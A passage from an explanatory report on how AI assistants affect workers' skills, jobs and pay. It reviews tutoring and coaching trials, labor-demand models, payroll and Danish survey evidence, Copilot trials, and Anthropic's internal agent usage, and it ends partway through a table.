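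A related design asks users to explain their thinking to the AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied 250 adults who solved Connect Four or Othello puzzles with an AI and then similar ones alone. Everyone made a first move before the AI became available. People who wrote out their reasoning in the chat tended to play better alone later (a correlation of 0.36), while those who just asked for the next move tended to play worse (−0.22). The study didn't assign anyone to explain their thinking, so it may be that better players had more thoughts to share.

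#### Hints

A hint helps only if the user still has to do the part worth learning. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) found that coach-like help can backfire. In one of their two experiments, 640 people solved word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (the answer is "book"). Some got the answer from an LLM, others got guidance (words associated with each clue), and a third group got no help.

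On later puzzles without AI, people who had received guidance scored 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had never had help. People who had been given only the answers did about as well as those who had never had help. In the other experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Those who had seen an LLM's list of creative strategies later had ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had worked alone.

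One likely reason for the puzzle result is that the guidance did the search for associated words, which is the skill the puzzle requires, and left participants only the last step. Kumar and colleagues also note that the guidance took longer to read than a bare answer, and participants had only one minute per puzzle. They couldn't reply to the AI and never found out whether their own answers were right. A conversational coach that gives feedback might do better, but the experiments show why withholding the answer isn't enough to make a tool a coach.

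#### Why ordinary assistants give too much away

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI models wait before helping, as good human helpers often do. A small language model plays a student and writes out its reasoning on a problem. A stronger model plays the teacher and sees this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it can wait or send one message. For comparison, 50 adults played the teacher on a set of 30 brain teasers.

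| On the brain teasers | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% of the time | 94% of the time |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that came close to the solution | 30% | 45% |

Teo and colleagues found that models gave students a full solution over twice as often as people did, and did so before the student had made much progress. Most of the models' messages still stopped short of a full solution, so the counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that models tend to give complete solutions where people give hints.

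The models stepped in much less often when they could see the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was correct. Across math, programming and brain teasers, they interrupted less than 3% of the time when the student would have succeeded. Telling them to step in only when truly necessary left the overall pattern much the same. This suggests letting users finish an attempt and giving the AI a reliable way to check it.

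The benchmark is a good test of how models offer help but a poor test of learning. The student "learned" only by seeing the earlier problem and the teacher's message again when it tried a new problem, and seeing them made no reliable difference. The teachers included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models may behave differently.

#### Worked examples

Hints are a poor choice for complete beginners. An online training module for workers, *Ask for a hint, not the answer*, recommends giving them worked answers instead, because a hint about an unfamiliar subject may leave them stuck. Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiments support this for writing, because people improved just by seeing a letter the AI had already revised.

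Worked examples are quick, but FutureEd notes that a student can skim the steps and move on without finding out what went wrong. A designer can prevent this by adding a question at each step, but the example then takes longer.

#### Marking uncertain passages

When an AI marks the doubtful parts of its own draft, the worker has a reason to check them. Checking takes little effort if there are few marks. But workers may stop reading the unmarked parts, so the marks have to be accurate.

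*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, offers some indirect evidence from cases in which the AI's confidence was low. When the AI's verdict was right, showing people the evidence it had found, without the verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no harm. Displays that included the verdict helped more when it was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong. A mark such as "check this against the maintenance log" might therefore be better than "probably correct". However, the study measured the quality of decisions, and people could make better decisions this way without learning anything.

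#### Withdrawing help as skill grows

Help that suits a beginner may hinder them later. A new support worker might start with full suggested replies, move on to hints after a month, and eventually write each reply unaided before getting comments. Krakauer's model shows why this could work. Under its simplest assumptions, cutting the share of steps a worker hands to AI from half to a fifth raises competence from 50% to 80% of the attainable level.

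It is hard to know when an AI tool should withdraw its help. Withdrawing it too early slows the work and lets errors reach customers, but if the tool waits too long, the worker gets used to relying on it. Workers therefore need to attempt occasional tasks without AI so the tool can measure what they can do, and these attempts also take time.

### Two large trials in Tennessee

Small experiments can show that a design works when people use it as intended. Two trials in Hamilton County, Tennessee, took place in ordinary middle schools, where students are about 11 to 14 years old.

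#### NUMI: guided help after mistakes

NUMI is a math practice program with videos, exercises and an AI tutor. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested it with more than 6,000 students during one class period in March 2026. Half used the same program without the AI, so the trial measured what the AI added.

Students with AI could press a button for help with the first step. The tutor then offered two first steps, one reflecting a common misconception, and the student had to choose. The button then disappeared until the student had tried two more questions. After a mistake, the tutor led the student through the solution step by step, while students without AI saw a plain worked solution.

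The researchers also required a randomly chosen half of the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Copying an answer would help them little, because they had to solve the next question themselves.

Among students under this rule, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer the next question correctly after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer but took nearly three minutes longer. On a question about the same material a week later, 40.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of students without AI. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). They did no better on a topic they hadn't practiced, which makes it more plausible that the tutor taught them something.

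The AI made almost no difference to later test scores for students who could move on whenever they liked. Without AI, the rule raised the share of students who got three in a row by 29 percentage points and kept students on the first exercise for almost seven minutes longer, but they did no better on the test a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the rule gives students a reason to use the help, and the AI makes the extra time worthwhile. This fits the results, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the combination is better than either part alone.

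#### Khanmigo: a tutor that students seldom asked

Khanmigo, an AI tutor inside the free online learning platform Khan Academy, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied it for two years in 18 schools. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in math used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual lessons, some of which used practice software without an AI tutor.

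The program raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for students who took part for all of the second year, when the program ran better. Both figures are for the whole program, including about half an hour of extra practice a week on Khan Academy.

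The AI itself seems to have added little. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations, while an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. Students in the program who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with greater improvement once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered.

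Almost all students (96%) tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

| | NUMI | Khanmigo |
|---|---|---|
| Length of use | One class period | Up to two school years |
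| Comparison | Same software without AI | Usual remedial lessons |
| When the tutor steps in | Automatically after mistakes | Mostly when the student asks |
| Effect of the whole program | Not measured | 0.06–0.08 SD per school year |
| What the AI added to practice software | About 3 percentage points on one question (could be chance) | No sign of a gain |

The program costs about $15 per student a year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars. The software is good value for a school that already runs remedial sessions, though mainly because of the practice.

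### Would these designs work in a job?

School results may not carry over to jobs. The students practiced problems with known answers during time set aside for learning. Workers' problems often have no known answer for the AI to check against, and a customer may be waiting while they think. But adults who need a skill to keep their job may be more willing to learn it than 12-year-olds in a remedial class.

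A field experiment at Gap, the clothing retailer, shows how badly a required procedure can go at work. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) put 388 employees into pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. All the pairs had Microsoft Copilot, and half used it however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

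Pairs that followed their own methods averaged 15.6 out of 22 points for their documents, while pairs assigned to the protocol averaged 10.7. Each group had 97 pairs, and 93 of those following their own methods produced a document, compared with 71 of those assigned to the protocol.

The experiment had serious flaws. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain some of the gap. An AI model graded the documents and gave longer ones higher scores, and allowing for length reduced the gap from 5.0 to 3.3 points. Of the 62 protocol pairs that produced a document and reported how they had worked, 23 couldn't connect with each other. The pairs that used Copilot together as instructed still scored well below the free pairs (12.5 compared with 17.2), but they weren't a random selection.

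The protocol had Copilot write the first draft, so it wasn't designed to teach, and the researchers didn't test what employees could later do without Copilot. The result therefore isn't evidence against asking workers to attempt a task first. But it suggests that employers should test a procedure before requiring it, because coordination and technical problems can easily outweigh its benefits.

### Why tools that give answers win

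#### Users prefer them

A hint is of no immediate use to a worker with a report due at five o'clock. *Ask for a hint, not the answer* describes a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos of designs that make people think before they accept an AI's output. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were the ones people liked least, so a software company that relies on user ratings would tend to remove them.

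Leaving the choice to users doesn't solve this. Students in the Tennessee trial mostly ignored Khanmigo, even though it was one click away in a compulsory session with a teacher present. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program that students used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions. After seeing how rarely students asked for help, Khan Academy redesigned its software in 2026 so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

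#### Employers see the output first

An employer sees a finished report immediately but may not learn for months whether the person who wrote it could do so alone. People can perform much better with AI than without it. According to the same training module, a 2026 meta-analysis of programming studies found that people who had used AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher when they could use it during the test. When they couldn't, they scored 0.06 lower, which is practically no difference.

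Even an employer who cares about skill may not recover the time spent on teaching. Suppose a teaching design adds three minutes to each of eight tasks a day. Over 60 working days, that adds up to 24 hours. If the worker then saves six minutes a day, the employer needs 240 working days, or about a year, to get those hours back. In a contact center with 60% annual turnover, many workers would leave before then and take the skill to another company. The worker has more reason to want the training than the employer does, but usually doesn't choose the software.

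Slower work during training is easier to justify if the skill prevents expensive mistakes. An airline might accept slower work from a trainee mechanic for a year if the mechanic then misses one fewer fault.

### What employers could measure or require

The most useful measurement is a short piece of work done without AI some weeks after training. To find out whether a tool caused any improvement, an employer could randomly assign teams to two versions of it, one that gives answers and one that prompts workers to try first. Comparing the teams' speed during the trial and their unaided work afterwards would show how much the second version slows work and what lasting effect it has. Where the job is mainly to check AI output, the test could use drafts with planted errors.

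Scores recorded during practice are a poor measure of learning. NUMI's rule greatly increased the number of students who got three questions in a row right, but students remembered no more a week later. A company that rewarded staff for completing AI coaching modules could likewise get more completed modules without more learning. Workers' own reports of what they learned are not much better, given that students who used the guarded tutor in Turkey overestimated how much they had learned.

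Employers could also change the tool's defaults instead of relying on workers' willpower. For a trainee, the software could hide its diagnosis until the trainee has entered one, and then explain how the two differ. In urgent cases, it could show the answer at once so that the customer doesn't have to wait, and save the case to teach from later.

Such a rule only works if managers allow time for it. If they keep the same hourly targets, trainees have good reason to type anything into the box to reveal the answer. It would make sense to lower the targets for tasks that use the rule, and to restrict the rule to a few skills the company really needs.

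### When the skill isn't worth keeping

For many tasks, the right design just gives the answer. *Ask for a hint, not the answer* advises workers to decide which skills to keep and let AI do the rest, such as formatting and tidying up. Making people practice these tasks would take time and gain them almost nothing.

AI that does part of a trainee's work can leave more time for learning. If software fills in the compliance forms, a trainee mechanic has more time to trace faults. The same software could complete the form without comment but have the trainee enter a diagnosis before it shows its own. If an employer required the trainee to put effort into both tasks, learning to fill in forms would take time away from repairs.

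The choice also depends on the worker. An analyst who only needs to read a survey in 20 languages can reasonably let AI translate all of it, but a trainee translator can't. An employer could give both the same model with different settings, to help the trainee learn and the analyst finish quickly.

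## What does AI assistance do to jobs and pay?

Even when AI coaching helps workers do more, their jobs and pay still depend on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, and on how many other people can do that work. So far, average employment and pay have barely changed, but young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen well behind others their age.

### When does higher productivity create jobs?

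The airline with better mechanics needed fewer of them because it had a fixed number of repairs to do. Usually, though, customers buy more when a service gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, *e*. A 1% price cut raises sales by about 2% if *e* is 2, but by only about 0.5% if *e* is 0.5.

Suppose that labor is the only input, wages stay the same and competition keeps prices in line with costs. If each worker produces *A* times as much as before, the price falls to 1/*A* of its old level, and customers buy *A*^*e* times as much. Each unit also takes only 1/*A* as much labor, so

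new employment ÷ old employment = *A*^*e* ÷ *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1).

Employment therefore rises if *e* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The airline is the extreme case, in which *e* is 0.

Sometimes the number of workers can't change quickly, because mechanics, for example, take years to train. Pay then has to adjust instead, and the same assumptions give

new pay ÷ old pay = *A*^((*e* − 1)/*e*).

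This is how the electrician with the cable stripper could earn less. The table uses a 15% productivity gain, the average among the support workers in *Generative AI at Work*.

| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Change in employment, if pay is fixed | Change in pay, if employment is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7% | −13% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | +15% | +7% |

Airline pilots are a historical case of high elasticity. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) describes how jet engines greatly increased the number of passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour. Demand for air travel then grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

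#### What the calculation leaves out

Most businesses pay for more than labor. If wages are half of a company's costs, a 15% gain in productivity lowers its price by about 7%, compared with 13% if wages are the only cost. With a demand elasticity of 2, employment would hardly change, instead of rising by 15%. The price may fall even less because the AI also costs money, and a company with few competitors may keep the savings as profit.

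The elasticity for one company also differs from the elasticity for its whole industry. The first company to cut its prices can take customers from its rivals and hire more people, even while the industry employs fewer. A study that compares companies with and without AI could therefore find job growth at the companies that use it, even as employment in the industry falls.

The calculation also treats workers as interchangeable and their tasks as fixed. But AI changes who can do a job and what the job includes, and much of the debate about AI and work is about these changes.

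### The case for steering AI towards workers

Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes the economist Autor's optimistic argument that AI could let more people with basic training make high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. Autor also expects rich countries to run short of workers before they run short of jobs, unless immigration policy changes massively.

Brynjolfsson worries more about power. Alan Turing's test asks whether a machine can imitate a person, and Brynjolfsson argues that many researchers still treat imitation as the goal. When AI helps people do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the gains. If AI instead copies what people already do, they lose this bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson uses the term "Turing Trap" for a situation in which people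 without power have no way to improve their position.

Once software has recorded a worker's knowledge, a company can own and transfer it, which isn't possible while the knowledge is only in the worker's head. A small example is the AI trained on expert support workers' chats.

Brynjolfsson also argues that automation creates less value in the long run. If machines had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but still relied on clay pots and horse-drawn carts. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Yet managers tend to prefer automation because labor is usually their biggest cost, and automating one task is easier than redesigning the business.

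#### Which technologies help workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues share this concern and propose a stricter test. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The value of a skill depends partly on its scarcity. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

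They sort technologies into five types, only one of which they consider good for workers without qualification.

| Type of technology | Example | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Depends on prices |
| Makes existing machines better | Faster cable stripper | Depends on prices |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | No |
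| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Helps some and may hurt others |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks, which need new skills to install | Yes |

Acemoglu and colleagues' hypothetical "Liftoff" tool belongs in the last row. It would train aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to compete against. The researchers admit that such tools may be rare. They also describe a real tool from Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, that helps engineers diagnose faults and reportedly halves the time they take to write maintenance reports. The researchers expect this tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians but have no data on its effect on pay.

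They believe the market produces too few pro-worker tools because leading companies expect automation to be more profitable and AI researchers prize machines that outperform people. Their nine policy proposals include changing how the tax code treats investment, funding suitable AI for health care and education, and protecting workers' expertise from being copied without permission.

Gans objects that the two parts of their definition usually conflict, because expanding what workers can do tends to make a skill less scarce, while raising its value usually requires scarcity. Gans also doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies in advance. An AI that supports teachers may lead schools to hire more of them, or it may let more people teach well, increasing competition for the jobs. Gans would start by identifying what the market fails to price, as economists do with pollution. This seems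 a fair criticism of the policy list, but the distinction between new and existing tasks is still useful for predicting who will face more competition.

### Can automation open jobs to more people?

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that automating a task can help most workers, even if the developers only wanted to replace people. In its model, a job has two tasks, one that needs a scarce skill and one that anybody can do. Splitting the job between two people would take too much coordination, so employers hire only people with the scarce skill to do both tasks, and everyone else has to work elsewhere for less.

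Suppose 100 skilled workers earn $100 a day in this industry, and 200 other people earn $60 a day outside it. An AI then takes over the task that needs the scarce skill, so all 300 people can do the job. Each produces $84 a day after subtracting the cost of the AI and the extra coordination. If employers competing for workers pay all of this out in wages, everyone earns $84. Total pay rises from $22,000 to $25,200 a day, and inequality falls. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

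The result depends on the 200 outsiders. If the skilled workers were the only workers, adopting the AI would just cut their pay from $100 to $84, an outcome called the Turing Trap. Even an AI that employers never adopt can hurt skilled workers, because the threat of adoption weakens their position in wage negotiations. The model also assumes that the industry can sell much more output and that workers, not employers, receive the gains.

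Agrawal and colleagues argue that technology that automates one worker's skill can augment other workers. Their main example is London's taxi drivers, who typically study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Phone maps now let anyone find their way without that training. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. Many probably drive only a few hours a week, so the rise in full-time work is smaller.

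#### Coaching can also make experts less scarce

The skilled workers in this example lose $16 a day because other people can now do their job. A good AI coach could have the same effect without automating anything. The studies in which the least skilled support workers gained most suggest this could happen in real jobs.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that one way for experts to avoid losing pay is to move to harder work. Doctors, for example, could leave routine cases to other staff and concentrate on complex ones. That requires enough complex cases, and an expert in payroll questions may have no harder work to move to. Total pay can still rise when experts lose pay, as in the invented example, so their losses are a stronger reason to protect or compensate them than to oppose coaching.

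### Why it matters which tasks AI removes

Autor and Neil Thompson, an economist also at MIT, examine how such changes affected pay in the past by comparing two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over (*Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson, 2026). The figures below come from their longer academic paper, *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), and pay is adjusted for inflation.

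| | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the simpler parts of the accounting clerk's job. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people qualified for it and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the hardest parts, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. This left mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do, so employment rose and pay fell.

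The argument relies on jobs being hard to split up. A worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated, so the hardest of these determines who qualifies for the job. Automating that task lets more people qualify, while automating an easy one only gives current workers more time for the hard ones. The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. For example, automating proofreading would save a professor some time but remove the need for an editorial assistant's main skill.

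#### Evidence from 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured how much expertise a task needed by the words in its description, treating rare words from a particular field, such as plumbing or ornithology, as a sign of specialized knowledge.

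When the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18% and employment tended to fall. Employment also rose and fell with the number of tasks in an occupation. Automation can therefore raise and lower employment at the same time, because it takes away some tasks and changes who is qualified to do the rest.

These are associations over four decades in which other things also changed. The growth of online shopping, for instance, probably created many of the new inventory jobs. The model also assumes that the elasticity of demand is above 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because companies needed only so much accounting, rather than because fewer people qualified.

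The theory predicts that, for an aircraft mechanic, software for paperwork would act like accounting software, while software that makes the diagnosis would act like the inventory scanner. An AI coach leaves the job as hard as before but lets more people do it. This should also lower experts' pay and raise employment, if customers want more repairs.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on employment. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to LLMs.

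Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

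Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Base pay grew at about the same rate in more exposed and less exposed occupations. However, the pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as software development.

#### Automation compared with augmentation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to measure whether people in an occupation mostly use AI to automate tasks or to augment their work. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall of about 10% in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. The association was weaker for older workers and close to zero for those over 40.

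Augmentation, or using AI to support workers, had no clear association with young workers' employment. Among more experienced workers, aged 41 to 49, a one-standard-deviation increase in augmentation was associated with a rise in employment of about 2%. The evidence that using AI to automate work is associated with fewer entry-level jobs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that augmentation creates jobs.

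Anthropic's categories are an imperfect measure because they record how involved the user stays, not who does the work. They also describe Claude's users, who may differ from the workers in the payroll records. Still, the pattern held with both older and newer Claude data.

#### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, such as employing more graduates and allowing more remote work. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when the researchers adjust for these differences. It covers companies that were in the payroll data from 2018 onwards.

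| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates were a prominent alternative explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring because they began rising in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a reply published in February, argues that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The payroll results support this argument, since adjusting for interest rates leaves the gap unchanged. The role of remote work is less settled. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it accounts for much more of the apparent effect of AI.

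Adjusting for education changes the estimated effect of AI the most, but the data can't show how to interpret that change. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, in which case the adjustment removes an effect wrongly attributed to AI. But if LLMs are best at the textbook knowledge that graduates learn, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

Some of the trend also began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022 it had returned to about its earlier relative level, so a return to normal doesn't explain the further decline since then.

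The 19% figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large national Census Bureau survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

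### What happened to Danish workers who used chatbots

The payroll study compares occupations and has no data on which companies use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has that information for Denmark. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers.

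In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work. About 28% used one every day, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours among chatbot users with those among similar workers who didn't use chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users, people who reported large time savings, or workers in any of the 11 occupations studied. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and employed about as many people as others did.

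The work itself had changed more. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with active AI programs reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. The entirely new tasks may be the kind that Acemoglu and colleagues hope for, but so far they haven't raised pay on average.

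Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did tended to move into better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This fits Autor's argument that AI can give people access to expert work. But people who are ready to change careers may be keener to try chatbots, so AI may not have caused the moves.

#### The decline in young workers' jobs

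The number of young people working in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies give their staff chatbots and then stop hiring juniors.

Comparing workers and companies that use chatbots with those that don't can't fully rule out an effect of AI on jobs and pay. If AI lowers pay or hiring throughout an occupation, it affects users and non-users alike, so the comparison misses the effect. Companies without chatbots may also have hired fewer trainees because they expected to need fewer later, or because they lost business to rivals with AI. And because employers and workers chose whether to adopt chatbots, the two groups may have differed in ways that hid a small effect.

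### Copilot at 66 companies

Microsoft ran a trial that helps explain why time savings may not show up in pay. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), 66 large companies gave M365 Copilot to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 office workers for six months in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used records from Microsoft's software to measure how people spent their time, but couldn't read the content of any work.

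The workers had spent nearly 12 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before and gained nearly four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

Time spent in meetings did not clearly change, although people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. The number of documents they completed did not clearly change either. Documents that several people worked on were finished about 25% sooner when the main author used Copilot regularly, but documents overall showed no clear speedup.

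Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed the habits they could change alone. A worker can handle email differently without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting or taking over a colleague's reports requires other people to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers with more close colleagues who had it didn't change their habits significantly more, so what the whole company does may matter more than what a team does. But even in the teams with more licenses, most colleagues had none.

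The trial didn't measure pay, employment or work quality. Workers may have used the extra time to think harder about the same number of documents, which could be valuable but wouldn't appear in the data.

### How can all these results be true?

For AI to change employment, the time it saves has to become extra output or lower costs, companies have to change their prices or staffing, and customers have to respond. The studies looked at different points in this process. Copilot saved its users time, but there was little sign that they produced more. If the labor demand calculation measured productivity by output, productivity would barely change, so we would not expect a change in jobs or pay. The Danish results are what we would expect if many other workplaces were at the same stage.

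The 15% gain among support workers is consistent with this, because customers were waiting in a queue and a worker who finished one chat sooner could start another. An office worker who clears the inbox by ten o'clock has no such queue, so a manager has to decide what to do with the time.

Overall employment can also stay stable while young people's jobs fall sharply. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and just over half of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. An 11% fall in that group amounts to less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample, which growth elsewhere can easily offset.

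Pay could stay flat because employers rarely cut wages and may instead leave vacancies unfilled. It could also stay flat on average if AI removes simple tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, since by Autor and Thompson's reasoning these changes would push pay in opposite directions.

The hardest results to reconcile are the US link between automation and fewer young workers and the Danish finding that workplaces adopting AI didn't cause the decline. Timing may account for some of the difference. The Danish records end in December 2024, while the gap in the US payroll data widened from an average of 13 points that year to about 20 by mid-2026. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations also fell furthest in the US states where people use Claude most, although those states probably differ in other ways. Repeating the Danish comparison with data from 2025 and 2026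 would show whether employers that use AI have since begun to hire fewer young people than those that don't.

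## Will AI stay in a supporting role as it grows more capable?

At the companies that use AI most, it already does much of the work it used to help with. AI agents write the code, and programmers tell them what to build and check the result. Most other employers have moved more slowly, and some that automated customer support have since hired people back. How long AI stays in a supporting role depends partly on how capable it becomes and partly on questions that better AI doesn't settle, such as who is responsible for its mistakes.

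### When the person supports the AI

An AI agent in late 2026 can take on a programming job that would occupy a skilled person for a day or more, write the code, run it and fix the errors. Agents also analyze data, draft documents and prepare workers for meetings by reading their email and calendars. An AI advisor suggests a test and leaves the mechanic to decide, but an agent automates the task itself. The worker's new tasks are to direct the agent, by setting a goal and answering its questions, and to check the result before accepting or rejecting it.

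Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Engineers kept most design decisions for themselves, but many called the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target".

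### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1. The study combines personnel, usage and calendar records with a staff survey and 17 interviews.

The ratio measures running time, not output. If an employee starts three agents and each runs for an hour, that counts as three hours. The researchers counted only sessions that employees started themselves, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed every employee works 40 hours a week.

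Evidence on output is more useful. Engineers each submitted about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. The researchers acknowledge that more changes needn't mean more useful software, so they also looked at quality. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), they compared agent-written and human-written code submitted by the same person, in the same month and in the same part of the codebase. Engineers later deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that people produced much more code after they started. But engineers chose when to start, and some may have started just as they took on a project that needed a lot of code.

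#### Human attention became the bottleneck

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, an agent on a ten-hour job would work for two hours and wait for eight. Doubling the agent's speed would save one hour, while doubling the person's response speed would save four. Better AI therefore speeds up this kind of work only a little unless it also needs less from people.

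People can't read everything the agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports researchers' estimates of how long reading it all would take at 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
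| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

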